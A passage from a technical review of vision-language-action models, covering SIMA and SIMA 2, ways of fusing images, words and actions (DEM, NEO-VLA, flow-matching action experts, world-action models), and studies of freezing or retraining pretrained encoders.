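Variety was not enough once there was a second object on the table. Accuracy on held-out combinations fell to between 10% and 16% in the sets with six colours, and to about 1% or less in the others. Eisermann and colleagues connect this to the binding problem, since the network now had to identify which object the arm was moving. In the six-colour sets, the network did badly even on familiar combinations, so it had trouble learning the task at all. Removing the joint angles also lowered accuracy on held-out combinations. With nine objects in six colours, it fell from 67% to 50% with two actions and from 66% to 19% with four, although the images contained all the information needed.

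The design of the network can matter as much as the world it learns in. León, Shanahan and Belardinelli (2020), in *Systematic Generalisation of Temporal Tasks through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, revisited negation in two grid worlds, with instructions in a formal language instead of English. They trained agents on about six instructions, the number at which Hill and colleagues' agent had scored below chance. All their image networks did similarly well on the training instructions, but only those whose filters fitted the grid could follow new ones, including new negations.

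Filters fit a tiled image well when each output describes exactly one tile. For example, if an image has 11 by 11 tiles, each 9 pixels wide, a filter 3 pixels wide that moves 3 pixels at a time turns the 99 pixels across into 33 positions, and a second such filter turns these into 11, one per tile. Filters that straddle the edges of tiles mix neighbouring objects, and the rest of the network has to separate them.

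So an agent doesn't always need 100 words to learn "not". León and colleagues measured success by whether an agent earned roughly twice as much reward when a new instruction pointed to a good object as when it pointed to a bad one, so their numbers can't be compared directly with 0.78. A kitchen isn't made of tiles that filters can be sized to fit, so varied experience remains the more practical remedy for a robot. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports that network design also mattered in CoinRun, a platform game. After training on the same 500 levels, agents with one convolutional network did better on new levels than agents with another. Hill and colleagues used one network design throughout, so a better-suited network might have narrowed the gap between their results in the grid and in the 3D room.

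### One agent in many games

The worlds in these studies were small, and each agent learned in only one or two of them. In *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds*, Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues (2024) trained a single Google DeepMind agent, SIMA, on commercial video games and research environments. The games included No Man's Sky, a game about exploring planets, and Goat Simulator 3. SIMA received the screen image and an instruction, and produced keyboard and mouse actions. It learned by imitating human players, not from its own mistakes as the DeepMind agents of 2017 and 2019 had. The team fine-tuned a pretrained image encoder and a pretrained video model on the games, and trained the rest of the network, including the part that processed instructions, from scratch.

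Across the seven environments tested, SIMA did 67% better on average than agents trained on only one environment. It seems to have learned skills in some games that helped in others, such as walking to a landmark or picking up an object of a certain colour.

The team also trained agents on all but one environment and tested them on the one left out. These agents nearly always beat an agent that received no instructions, and in some cases matched a specialist agent trained only on the left-out environment. However, the image and video encoders had often been trained on images from that environment. Goat Simulator 3 was the exception, because the encoders had never been fine-tuned on it. There the agent trained on the other environments still did about as well as the specialist, but the specialist had little data to learn from, which made it easier to match. The specialist was better at actions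 peculiar to the game, while the other agent was better at common skills.

To measure the value of pretraining, the team replaced the pretrained encoders with an image network that learned from scratch. The resulting agent was clearly worse overall, though the difference was statistically significant in only four of the seven environments. This is the closest these studies come to a direct comparison between learning everything in the simulated world and starting from pretrained parts. The comparison is imperfect because the replacement network also had a different design, and the team trained it only once.

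On a set of tasks in No Man's Sky, SIMA succeeded 34% of the time, experienced human players 60%, and an agent trained without instructions 11%. The last figure shows how far an agent can get by doing whatever usually makes sense in the scene. SIMA relied on such habits too, and the team reduced this with a technique called classifier-free guidance. For each possible action, the agent computes one score with the instruction and one without it, and exaggerates the difference:

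$$
s_{\text{guided}}=s_{\text{with}}+\lambda\,(s_{\text{with}}-s_{\text{without}})
$$

Suppose that "open the menu" scores 2.5 with or without the instruction, while "pick up the axe" scores 2 with it and 1 without it. At $\lambda=1$, guidance takes each action's score with the instruction and adds the amount by which the instruction raised it. The guided scores are 2.5 and 3, so the agent picks up the axe. SIMA did noticeably worse without this correction in three research environments. Learning words together with actions therefore didn't ensure that the agent gave the words enough weight.

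### The successor built on Gemini

SIMA learned language only from descriptions of gameplay, so its vocabulary was limited to those descriptions. In *SIMA 2*, the SIMA Team (2025) replaced the whole design with Gemini Flash-Lite, a small version of Google's general-purpose model. They fine-tuned it on a mixture of recorded gameplay and Gemini's ordinary training data, then trained it further by reinforcement learning in the games. SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as SIMA in the training games.

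Two results suggest that SIMA 2 needed training on both web data and gameplay. Without training in the games, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded at 3.2% of tasks and the larger Gemini Pro at 7.0%, despite considerable effort to find good prompts. A model can know what a campfire is without knowing which keys to press to reach it. SIMA 2 could follow instructions in French, German and Mandarin, although all its gameplay instructions were in English. When the team asked it to go to the house coloured like a ripe tomato, it went to the red one. Evidently, words learned from web data could direct movements learned in games, which is hard to reconcile with the view that an agent must learn each word by acting.

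The team also tested both agents in games that neither had trained on. In Minecraft, SIMA succeeded only at harvesting dirt and fighting a spider, while SIMA 2 completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories. Much has been written about Minecraft, so Gemini may have already known much of what the tasks required. The Viking survival game ASKA is a better test of how the agents handle an unfamiliar game because it has been on sale only since June 2024. SIMA 2 also did better there. SIMA struggled to recognise a campfire drawn in an unfamiliar style, while SIMA 2 spotted one in the distance and walked over to it.

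These tasks are hard for people too. Players who were new to the games succeeded on their first attempts at about 19% of a sample of Minecraft tasks and 32% of a sample from ASKA. The SIMA Team warn against comparing these rates directly with the agent's, since people mostly ran out of time whereas the agent searched badly. SIMA 2 also differs from SIMA in its model, its data and its use of reinforcement learning, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from Gemini. Training on games also lowered the agent's scores by about 15% on a mathematics test and 20% on a science test, relative to the original model.

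The last experiment with SIMA 2 is the clearest case of situated learning among these larger agents. In ASKA, Gemini scored recordings of the agent's attempts from 0 to 100, with 50 counting as success, and the agent then trained on those scored attempts without human demonstrations. On a fixed set of tasks, the agent at first succeeded on less than a quarter and eventually on all of them, with an average score above that of experienced players. It learned to put out a campfire and to find objects it had never encountered in training, such as a rain collector. In a second setting, the agent practised in photorealistic city scenes generated by Genie 3, a model that produces interactive worlds. It also improved on most of its tasks in natural landscapes, where it had not practised.

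Gemini judged the agent in both settings, so some of the gain may come from the agent learning what Gemini rewards. A test in the game ASKA avoids that problem. After practising on tasks that Gemini proposed, the agent followed a person's instructions and built a shelter within an hour, getting much further through the game than SIMA 2 had before the practice.

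## Network designs that combine images, words and actions

Replacing SIMA's design with Gemini changed where images and instructions were combined, and robot models also differ in this respect. In some, the instruction "put the red mug in the sink" affects only the last part of the network, which produces the movement. In others, the words and the image of the mug interact from the first layer. Combining them early gives the instruction more influence over what the network extracts from the image, but it usually means running a large network for every new image.

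### Meeting in the action head

In *Decoupling Vision, Language, and Action for Efficient Multi-Task Robot Policies*, Sun, Liang and colleagues (2026) built a policy called DEM that combines image and language inputs as late as possible. It consists of an image encoder (DINOv3), a language encoder (NeoBERT) and an action head that outputs movements. They use robot data to train the action head from scratch and fine-tune DINOv3, and they keep NeoBERT frozen.

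For the mug, DINOv3 turns the pictures from a scene camera and a wrist camera into 512 vectors, and NeoBERT turns the instruction into at most 32. The action head starts with one action token for each of the next 16 movements and updates these tokens in eight blocks. Each block uses cross-attention, which lets an action token collect information from the image and word vectors. If $q$ is a query computed from the action token, and $k_j$ and $v_j$ are a key and a value computed from image or word vector $j$, the token receives

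$$
\sum_j \alpha_j v_j,\qquad \alpha_j=\frac{e^{q\cdot k_j/\sqrt d}}{\sum_m e^{q\cdot k_m/\sqrt d}}
$$

where $d$ is the length of the query. The weight $\alpha_j$ is large when the query and the key point in similar directions.

An action token enters the first block with no information from the instruction, so its query there can't favour red patches over blue ones. In that block it can attend to the words "red mug", and from the second block on its query can select the patches that show the red mug. The image and word vectors never change each other, so they interact only through the action tokens.

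Sun and colleagues compared DEM with seven other policies on 18 tasks in simulated kitchens, with 500 demonstrations per task. They tested with reworded instructions and new layouts, and measured speed and energy on the same workstation. Five of the policies were:

| Policy | Vision and language parts | Success | Calls per second | Energy per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEM | Separate | 55.6% | 163 | 2.1 J |
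| TurboVLA | Separate | 46.3% | 51 | 3.1 J |
| ReactVLA | Separate | 41.9% | 81 | 5.8 J |
| GR00T N1.7 | One backbone | 56.9% | 19 | 13.7 J |
| π0.5 | One backbone | 54.6% | 10 | 31.7 J |

DEM has 417 million parameters and had no earlier robot training, yet it matched backbones of about 3 billion parameters. The 1.3-point gap between DEM and GR00T N1.7 is well within sampling error. DEM is fast partly because it stores the instruction's vectors until a new command arrives, which a backbone that mixes words and images can't do in the same way. The lower scores of TurboVLA and ReactVLA suggest that separate encoders work this well only with good components.

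The test required little understanding of language, because every instruction referred to one of 18 trained tasks and so had to convey only about 4.2 bits. Sun and colleagues point to a half-million-parameter policy that scored 95.1% on LIBERO, a popular set of simulated robot tasks, with a task number in place of the instruction. DEM's result therefore shows that late fusion is enough for familiar tasks, but leaves open whether it is enough for new combinations of words.

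Cross-attention can also come earlier. The network in *Toward Embodiment Equivariant Vision-Language-Action Policy* (2025) first combines the outputs of DINOv2 and SigLIP, then alternates attention among image patches with cross-attention between image and text, so the words can influence the visual information before it reaches the action part. Another layer compresses the result into 64 vectors. The pretrained vision and language parts are frozen, which leaves 122 million weights to train. The compression reduces the computation in the action part, but the 64 vectors must encode both the location of the mug and the direction of its handle.

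### Meeting in the language model

In the usual recipe, the word "red" can first interact with the mug's patches in the first layer of the language model, after the connecting layer. The model then has dozens of layers to combine them. Each vector in a language model can take information only from earlier vectors in the sequence. If the picture comes first, the words can use the patches, but the patch vectors are the same for every instruction. If the instruction comes first, the vector for a patch on the mug can reflect that the robot is looking for a red mug.

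The image encoder finishes before either of these happens. If a developer freezes both the encoder and the language model, only the connecting layer needs training, which takes little data and computation. However, the robot still has to run the whole language model for every decision.

Builders who want the same network to output movements can write them as tokens, as OpenVLA's developers did. They divide the range of each number, from $a_{\min}$ to $a_{\max}$, into $K$ equal bins and replace the number $a$ with the index of its bin:

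$$
k=\left\lfloor K\,\frac{a-a_{\min}}{a_{\max}-a_{\min}}\right\rfloor
$$

The robot later moves by the value at the centre of that bin, so the error is at most $(a_{\max}-a_{\min})/2K$. Suppose the gripper can move up to 2 cm either way in one step, and the demonstration moves it 0.5 cm to the right. With 21 bins, that movement falls in bin 13, whose centre is at 0.57 cm. The error can reach about 1 mm with 21 bins and 0.08 mm with 256.

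The next-token loss treats each bin as a separate word, so the model has to learn from data that bin 13 is close to bin 14.

Action tokens require no new network parts, but generating them one at a time is slow. Sixteen movements of seven numbers each take 112 passes through the language model. According to Kadam and Parsa, the largest version of RT-2 ran at 1 to 3 Hz (decisions per second) and OpenVLA at about 6 Hz on a single desktop graphics card. A later method, FAST, shortens the sequence by using the discrete cosine transform to describe a series of movements as a sum of waves. If the gripper moves steadily in one direction, sixteen equal numbers become one non-zero number. Models using FAST trained up to five times faster. VLA-0 instead writes movements as ordinary digits, which leaves the vision-language model unchanged, but it runs at only 4 Hz.

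### A worked example: the Interactive Agent Foundation Model

The model that Durante and colleagues proposed in 2024 combines a connecting layer with action tokens and trains every part. Its image encoder $E$ came from CLIP and its language model $F$ from OPT-125M, with a linear layer $\ell$ between them. With $W$ for the instruction, $V_t$ for the picture at step $t$ and $A_t$ for the movement tokens, the model predicts

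$$
\hat A_t=F\big(W,\ \ell(E(V_1)),A_1,\ \dots,\ \ell(E(V_{t-1})),A_{t-1},\ \ell(E(V_t))\big)
$$

For the mug, the sequence would start with the words of the instruction, followed by recent pictures and the movements the robot made after each one. Because the words come first, the vectors for the mug's patches can take up information from "red mug" inside the language model. The model outputs one token for each direction of movement and rotation, chosen from 21 bins, and one for opening or closing the gripper.

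The pretraining loss has three parts. The text loss is the usual one for predicting the next word $w_j$ of the instruction:

$$
L_{\text{text}}=-\sum_j \log p(w_j\mid w_{<j})
$$

For the image loss, an operation $M$ hides 75% of the patches in each picture, and a decoder $D$ tries to reconstruct them from the encoder's output. The operation $U$ selects the hidden patches, so only these count:

$$
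L_{\text{image}}=\sum_t \big\lVert U(V_t)-U\big(D(E(M(V_t)))\big)\big\rVert^2
$$

The action loss is for predicting each movement token $a_{t,i}$ from everything that came before it:

$$
L_{\text{action}}=-\sum_t\sum_i \log p(a_{t,i}\mid W,V_{\le t},A_{<t},a_{t,<i})
$$

Durante and colleagues add the text, image and action losses and divide by the number of tokens in the sample. The text loss doesn't depend on the pictures, because the instruction comes before them, and the image loss doesn't depend on the words. Only the action loss rewards the model for connecting words with pictures. Apart from what CLIP had already learned from captions, the model can therefore learn what "red mug" refers to during this pretraining only by predicting what someone did with one.

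The training data consisted of 13.4 million frames from two simulated robot arms and two video games, Minecraft and Bleeding Edge. The game recordings had no instructions, so GPT-4V generated them. Pretraining took 175 hours on 192 graphics processors, which is modest by current standards.

On the CALVIN robot benchmark, the pretrained model completed a first task 64.8% of the time after fine-tuning, compared with 20.6% for the same network without pretraining. The pretrained model completed five tasks in a row only 1.9% of the time. On Language Table, where an arm pushes blocks, pretraining raised success only from 40% to 42%. The pretraining data included both benchmarks' training sets, so the gain on CALVIN may come from more practice on the same data rather than from what the model learned in the games. The model also predicted players' actions in both games better after pretraining,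 but that gain may also come from more practice on the same data.

The hospital experiment is a better test of transfer, because the pretraining data contained nothing similar. Cameras recorded patients in intensive care, and nurses rated each patient's state on the Richmond Agitation-Sedation Scale. The model had to choose among ten ratings, write captions for the videos and answer questions about them. The team scored the captions and answers by perplexity. A perplexity of 93 means that the model was as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 93 equally likely ones, so lower is better.

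| Model | Sedation accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP and OPT, frozen, with a trained linear layer between them | 55.4% | 93.3 |
| CLIP and OPT, all weights trained | 92.6% | 102.7 |
| Full design, without pretraining on games and robots | 70.3% | 100.0 |
| Full design, with pretraining on games and robots | 95.7% | 106.3 |

Training CLIP and OPT on the hospital data, rather than keeping them frozen, raised accuracy by 37 points. Pretraining on games and robots added 25 points to the full design, which encodes several frames together as video, but the result was only three points better than simply training CLIP and OPT. Most of the improvement over the frozen model therefore came from training its existing parts, and little of it required experience of acting. The frozen model also had far fewer trainable weights, so the comparison doesn't show which part needed to change.

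Text prediction got worse whenever the language model's weights changed, and it was worst after pretraining on games and robots. One possible reason is that the pretraining did not include describing pictures. Another is overfitting, since all four models trained for 20 epochs (passes through the data) at the same learning rate, and the team's game models had begun to overfit within five.

### Meeting in the first layer

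Even in this jointly trained model, the image encoder processes a picture without any text as input. Some recent networks have no separate image encoder and instead process images in the language model's own layers. *From Pixels to Words* (Diao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such vision-language model, NEO-ov. NEO-ov extends NEO, an earlier design from a 2025 paper with the same main title.

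In NEO-ov, two small filter layers turn each square of 32 by 32 pixels into one vector, and these vectors join the words in a single sequence. Number the pictures 1, 2 and so on, and let $u_i$ be the number of the picture that token $i$ belongs to, or 0 for a word. Token $i$ can use information from token $j$ if

$$
j\le i\quad\text{or}\quad u_i=u_j>0
$$

The first condition is the left-to-right rule of language models. The second lets all patches of one picture attend to each other, as in an image encoder. If the instruction comes before the picture, the patches that show the mug can respond to "red mug" from the first layer, while their vectors still closely reflect the original pixels.

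NEO-ov still relies on separate language training because most of its layers come from Qwen3, a language model trained on text. Diao and colleagues first trained mainly the new parts on about 20 million image-text pairs, to preserve Qwen3's language ability. They then trained all the weights on nearly 60 million mixed samples and about 6 million instruction examples.

At 2 billion parameters, NEO-ov scored higher than Qwen3-VL, which has an image encoder, on general image questions (80.0 against 78.4 on MMBench) and on diagrams (81.4 against 76.9). It scored lower on reading text in images (81.2 against 85.8 on OCRBench) and on documents (91.2 against 93.3). If encoders were the main reason that models miss fine detail, removing the encoder should have helped most with small text. However, the two models also trained on different data, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the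 encoder.

Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, made a controlled comparison. They trained language models of 11 sizes on the same data, once with a SigLIP 2 encoder and once with raw patches. For each type they fitted the lowest loss reachable with an amount of computation $C$:

$$
L(C)=E+K\,C^{-\gamma}
$$

Here $E$ is the loss that no amount of computation removes, and $\gamma$ sets how quickly the rest shrinks. On text alone, the two curves nearly coincided. On images and text, the models without an encoder needed more computation at every size tested, about 1.6 times as much at the largest budget. However, their loss fell faster as computation increased, and the fitted curves cross at about $6\times10^{21}$ operations. That is far more computation than the team's own runs used, but about a thousandth of that behind a recent flagship model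 such as Kimi K2.5. The estimate depends on the curves keeping their shape beyond the tested range.

The early disadvantage may arise because only text tokens contribute to the loss, so the patch vectors improve only to the extent that the text predictions depend on them. At first the patch vectors contain little useful information, so they receive little attention and improve slowly. In the 8-billion-parameter model, one layer's share of attention on image tokens then rose from 0.22 to 0.65 while the loss dropped sharply. After that, the early layers of the language model did much of what an encoder would have done. A model that starts with a pretrained encoder skips the slow early phase.

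The point at which models without an encoder catch up also depended on the subject. They should catch up first on science questions, where pictures mostly hold symbols and simple diagrams, and much later on captions, reading text and computer screens. A robot's camera pictures are closer to the second group, so a pretrained encoder is still likely to save a robot builder a lot of computation, unless someone else has already trained a large model without one, such as Google's Gemma 4 12B Unified.

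### An action expert that uses the backbone

A large backbone can't run fast enough to control an arm directly, and bins give only approximate movements. An action expert is meant to solve both problems, and it usually learns by flow matching. During training, flow matching takes a recorded movement $a$, draws random noise $\epsilon$ of the same size, and mixes them in proportions set by a number $\tau$ between 0 and 1. The expert $v_\theta$ receives the mixture and the context $C$, meaning the backbone's vectors for the pictures, the instruction and the robot's state. It learns to predict the direction from the noise to the movement:

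$$
a_\tau=(1-\tau)\,\epsilon+\tau a,\qquad \text{loss}=\big\lVert v_\theta(a_\tau,\tau,C)-(a-\epsilon)\big\rVert^2
$$

To produce a movement, the system starts from fresh noise at $\tau=0$ and takes small steps in the predicted direction. With ten steps,

$$
a_{\tau+0.1}=a_\tau+0.1\,v_\theta(a_\tau,\tau,C)
$$

If the correct movement is 4 cm to the right and the noise is −1, the direction is $4-(-1)=5$. Ten steps of 0.5 then take the value from −1 to 4.

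Flow matching is most useful when several good movements are possible. If half the demonstrations pass an obstacle 4 cm to its left (−4) and half pass 4 cm to its right (+4), a network trained to output one number with the smallest squared error would output the average, 0, and hit the obstacle. If the expert has learned the directions well, flow matching moves noise that starts to the right of centre to +4 and noise that starts to the left to −4. Action tokens can also represent both options, because the model predicts a probability for each bin.

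DEM's action head uses a variant that learns the average direction over the whole path, so it needs one pass instead of a series of small steps. Sun and colleagues attribute much of DEM's speed to this variant.

Kadam and Parsa call flow matching the default in leading systems. In π0, a 2024 model from Physical Intelligence, the action expert attends to the backbone's vectors at every layer. When the robot receives "put the red mug in the sink", the backbone combines the words with the mug's patches, and the expert turns the result into a series of movements. This takes 73 milliseconds on a desktop graphics card, and the arm can follow the series at up to 50 movements per second. This design needs a lot of robot data, about 10,000 hours for π0. An untrained expert can also damage what the backbone has learned, so some developers stop the expert's training signal from reaching the backbone.

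In *From Pixels to Actions*, Fan, Diao and colleagues (2026) built NEO-VLA by attaching an action expert to a backbone without an image encoder. Each layer of the expert uses the stored vectors from one of the backbone's 40 layers. To test which backbone layers to use, they compared three 28-layer experts that used the first 28, the last 28, or 28 spread over all of them. With a frozen backbone, the versions that included early layers did better than the one limited to late layers. After the whole system had trained on robot data, a mixture of early and late layers worked best. They also found that replacing the internal vectors for one scene with those from another in early layers disturbed the predicted movements much more than doing so in late layers.

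This agrees with the earlier finding that linear probes recover slant and direction best from an encoder's middle layers. In a conventional system, the expert can use any layer of the language model, but all these layers come after the encoder's final output. NEO-VLA also did better than policies built on Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3 with the same expert and robot data. Fan and colleagues caution that the backbones differed in size and pretraining, so they can't credit the gain to the missing encoder alone.

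NEO-VLA places the pictures before the instruction. If it follows the same attention rule as NEO-ov, the word vectors can draw on the mug's patches from the first layer onward, but the patch vectors don't depend on the words. Given the same pictures, the expert would then receive the same visual vectors whether the instruction named the red mug or the blue one, and only the word vectors would indicate which mug to pick up.

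The action transformer in *CogACT2* (2026) processes the backbone's final image and word vectors together with the action tokens, and every layer updates both, so each can influence the other. The vectors for the mug's patches can therefore change as the planned movement takes shape. This makes CogACT2 slower, because its action transformer has to update the image and word vectors again at every step of flow matching, whereas NEO-VLA runs its backbone once for all ten steps.

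### Predicting future pictures along with movements

Recorded movements teach a vision-language-action model only a limited amount about how objects behave. Kadam and Parsa describe another family, world-action models, which mostly start from a model pretrained to generate video. They predict the coming pictures $O$ and the movements $A$ together from the current observation $o$ and the instruction $\ell$. By the product rule of probability,

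$$
p(O,A\mid o,\ell)=p(O\mid o,\ell)\;p(A\mid O,o,\ell)
$$

The first factor describes what the kitchen will look like while the mug moves to the sink, and the second describes which movements lead from one picture to the next. UniPi, an early example, uses a separate model for each. A video generator produces a clip of the red mug going into the sink, and a second model works out the movements from successive frames. The instruction and the mug interact inside the video generator, where the words determine which object moves.

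This division reduces the need for robot data, because a model can learn the first factor from any video of people handling things and needs recordings with known movements only for the second. The same probability can also be split in the other order, into the movement and then the resulting picture. Predicting that picture is close to the training objective that, under ideal conditions, Rakelly and colleagues proved to preserve all the information a policy needs.

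Generating video of the future takes a lot of computation. DreamZero, a model with 14 billion parameters, controls a robot at about 7 Hz, but only after its developers made it 38 times faster, which implies that each decision previously took more than five seconds. The Unified Video Action model learns one representation for video and movements but can skip generating the video when it acts. VLA-JEPA and LeWAM predict vectors for future frames instead of pixels, so they don't have to reproduce irrelevant detail. A loss over all pixels gives little weight to a mug's handle because the handle fills so few of them. A loss on vectors could give it more weight, if the encoder that produces the vectors preserves information about the handle.

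Video models are weaker at language. According to Kadam and Parsa, UniWAM's developers argue that video pretraining teaches a model how scenes change, but not how to follow or reason about language. UniWAM adds a reasoning module to do this. In the mug example, a video model might generate a plausible clip in which the wrong mug ends up in the sink.

### Explicit links between separate parts

Another approach leaves the pretrained models unchanged and adds a component solely to connect words to objects. *ESCA* (Huang, Keoliya and colleagues, 2025) does this with scene graphs, which list the objects in a picture, their properties and the relations between them.

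Given the instruction about the mug, a vision-language model first lists the relevant concepts, such as "mug", "red", "sink" and "in". A detection model finds candidate objects and another model traces their outlines. SGClip, a version of CLIP that the team fine-tuned on 87,000 captioned videos, then scores each outlined region. For a region $\sigma$ and a score $s$, the probability that it is red is

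$$
P(\text{red}\mid\sigma)=\frac{e^{s(\sigma,\text{red})}}{e^{s(\sigma,\text{red})}+e^{s(\sigma,\text{not red})}}
$$

CLIP often fails to match colours to objects when it compares a whole scene with a caption. Scoring one region at a time largely avoids this problem, because each region contains little besides the object being scored. To score a relation, SGClip uses a crop that contains both objects, each tinted a different colour. The vision-language model receives the most relevant facts as text, together with the marked picture, and plans the next action.

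The team tested ESCA with four models from 2024 and early 2025. In simulated manipulation tasks, it raised GPT-4o's success rate from 23.5% to 34.4%, while a standard object detector raised it to 28.5%. The simulator supplied the coordinates of every object, so ESCA mainly had to identify which one the instruction referred to. In navigation, the gains were between 1 and 4 percentage points. InternVL, an open model, went from 47.3% to 51.7%.

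Huang, Keoliya and colleagues also inspected 60 of InternVL's navigation tasks by hand and report that perception errors fell from 69% to 30%. If these are shares of the failures and the 60 tasks are typical, the overall success rates imply that perception failures fell from about 36 to 15 per 100 tasks, while other failures rose from about 16 to 34. An agent can identify a kettle correctly and still take a bad route to it. ESCA calls several large models before each decision, and the team considers it too slow to control a robot's joints directly.

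Wulff, Tavella and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment*, added a link between words and movements to a two-level system. Gemma 3, a vision-language model, breaks an instruction into steps such as "move the green circle near to the green star", and SmolVLA, a small robot model, carries them out. The two models had been trained separately, so nothing ensured that a step described what the robot did.

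A third model scores how well a step fits the image and the movements. It uses frozen SigLIP 2 encoders for the image and the text, and a small network that encodes the movements and uses them to adjust the image vector. The team trained it with CLIP's contrastive loss, pairing each image and its movements with the human description of that step. They then had the two-level system produce several pairs of steps and movements for the same situation, and trained Gemma to prefer the best-scoring pair to the worst.

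On held-out recordings from Language Table, the average movement error was 0.163 after this training and 0.164 after ordinary supervised training. The generated steps had less word overlap with the human descriptions (BLEU 0.063 against 0.111). Wulff and colleagues present the method as a way to get comparable results with less annotation. However, the training started from the supervised model and ran for only 100 more training steps, and the scoring model had also learned from human descriptions.

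The movement error is also a weak test of the link between words and actions. SmolVLA's error was still 0.158 when it received the correct steps written by people, so better steps could hardly have lowered the error from 0.163. Scoring with the original SigLIP 2, which ignores the movements, gave the same 0.163 error and slightly more word overlap. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that including the movements in the score improved the link.

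## Experiments that freeze, retrain or shield the pretrained parts

Most of these designs start from pretrained weights, so their builders must decide which weights to update on robot data. In 2023, developers commonly froze image encoders. Voltron, an encoder from a Stanford-led team, learned from captioned videos of people handling objects by filling in hidden parts of the frames and generating captions. Its developers then froze it and trained small networks on top for tasks such as predicting where to grasp. This approach was appealing because many robots could share one good encoder. Vision-language-action models such as OpenVLA mostly fine-tuned all their weights instead, which adapts the network to the robot but may overwrite what it learned from the web.

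### What a frozen image encoder costs

Zhang and colleagues ran the most complete test of freezing in January 2026, using VLM4VLA, their method for comparing backbones. They used a deterministic policy instead of flow matching because a flow-matching policy's success rate could vary by as much as 20 points between repeated runs from the same starting position. Their policy receives one camera image and the instruction but not the arm's joint angles, so it has to rely on what the backbone extracts from the image.

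They trained each policy three times: with all weights trainable, with the image encoder frozen, and with only the word vectors frozen. They also trained the same networks from random weights. The CALVIN score is the average number of tasks, out of five, that the policy completes in a row in an unfamiliar scene. For SimplerEnv, they trained the policy on BridgeV2, a set of real-robot recordings, and tested it in simulation on four tasks, such as picking up a carrot. Each cell gives the CALVIN score followed by the SimplerEnv success rate.

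| Backbone | All weights trained | Image encoder frozen | Word vectors frozen | From random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 3.86; 48% | 2.86; 24% | 3.85; 47% | 1.38; 16% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 4.06; 47% | 2.82; 26% | 3.87; 49% | 1.77; 18% |
| PaliGemma | 3.51; 55% | 0.50; 13% | 3.49; 52% | 1.13; 15% |

Freezing the encoder lowered every backbone's CALVIN score by at least one task and its SimplerEnv score by roughly half or more. The number of trainable weights doesn't explain this. With its encoder frozen, the larger Qwen model still had 7.6 billion trainable weights, twice as many as the smaller model has in total, yet it did much worse than the fully trainable smaller model.

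The most striking result is in the PaliGemma row, where the policy with a frozen encoder did worse on CALVIN than the same network trained from random weights. The pretrained language model was free to adapt, but it evidently couldn't make up for visual vectors that suited the task badly. Pretraining was still necessary, since the last column shows that every backbone performed very poorly without it. The best policies started from web-trained weights and fine-tuned them.

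Low image resolution doesn't seem to explain the loss from freezing the smaller Qwen encoder. When the team raised the image width from 224 to 768 pixels, the loss grew slightly, from 1.00 to 1.12 tasks. With the encoder trainable, the extra pixels made almost no difference.

### Teaching the encoder robot actions first

Two other explanations were plausible. The encoder may have had little practice with simulated pictures, or pictures of any kind may have taught it the wrong things for controlling an arm. To tell these explanations apart, Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL 4B an extra round of training before turning it into a policy. They converted the real robot's movements in BridgeV2 into tokens with FAST and trained the model to predict them from the real camera pictures, in a question-and-answer format. In one version they trained only the language model, and in another they also trained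 the image encoder. They then trained a policy from each version, with the encoder either frozen or trainable.

| Parts trained on action tokens first | SimplerEnv, encoder then frozen | SimplerEnv, encoder then trained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 56.3% |
| Language model only | 28.0% | 56.3% |
| Language model and image encoder | 45.7% | 59.4% |

Since this extra training used only real photographs, practice with simulated pictures can't explain the jump from 27.6% to 45.7%. The encoder seems to have lacked information about movement that training on questions and captions doesn't teach. Other results in the study support this. The team tested seven versions of Qwen2.5-VL that had extra training on tasks such as pointing at objects, judging distances or answering questions about robot recordings. All seven made slightly worse policies than the original model, by 0.01 to 0.18 CALVIN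 tasks, even though one had improved by about 20% at pointing.

The experiment is good evidence that an encoder needs to learn from actions at some stage, but it doesn't show that an encoder taught on one robot would work on another. The extra training used BridgeV2, the same recordings that later trained the policy, so the encoder had already adapted to this robot's movements before the team froze it. In the successful version, the team trained the encoder and the language model together, and no version trained the encoder alone. Even after the extra training, the frozen encoder remained about ten points behind one that stayed trainable throughout.

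### How much the scores can bear

Each SimplerEnv score comes from 96 trials, 24 for each task. With that many trials, a policy that succeeds half the time would usually score between about 40% and 60%. The 95% interval for the jump from 27.6% to 45.7% runs from about 5 to 31 points, so the gain is probably real but its size is very uncertain. The rise from 56.3% to 59.4% is only three extra successes and could easily be chance, as could the small changes in SimplerEnv scores when the team froze the word vectors.

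The team also reported each policy's best result from up to ten checkpoints and three ways of executing the predicted movements, which makes every score somewhat too high. The CALVIN results are more reliable because each comes from 1,000 sequences. Their sampling error is about 0.05 tasks per score, while freezing the encoder lowered scores by 1.0 to 3.0 tasks.

The study only weakly supports Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that the main bottleneck is the visual part rather than the language part, because on the language side they froze only the table of word vectors. Robot instructions use a small part of that table, so freezing it should matter little. The dozens of layers that combine the words with the picture were trainable in all these runs. Training the language model on action tokens first didn't help either, but the model then trained on the same movements again as part of the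 policy. A fair comparison would freeze the language model's layers and leave the vision encoder trainable.

Some developers have adopted the part of the finding that holds. *Rho*, a robot model from September 2026, keeps its word vectors frozen and trains its encoder and language layers at a lower learning rate than its action expert (*Rho*, 2026).

A backbone's general ability did not reliably predict its robot-benchmark scores either. Across nine backbones, scores on standard image-understanding tests correlated with CALVIN scores at 0.84, but with SimplerEnv at −0.36 and with LIBERO at −0.19. With so few backbones, neither negative correlation differs reliably from zero. The team also scaled down the scores of two model families that were evaluated on fewer of the tests, so the 0.84 depends partly on that adjustment.

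Zhang and colleagues did not use a physical robot. *GigaBrain-0.7* (Ye, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared backbones on real robot arms and also found no consistent benefit from size. Its 3.5-billion-parameter policy with PaliGemma 2 folded a shirt in 30% of trials, while larger policies with Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 never did. On picking up fruit, Gemma 4 scored 92%, PaliGemma 2 88% and Qwen3.5 12%. Each task usually had only 10 to 20 trials, and the backbones processed images of different sizes. The comparison supports the point about general ability, but it did not measure how much freezing reduces performance on a real robot.

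### How an untrained action expert can damage the backbone

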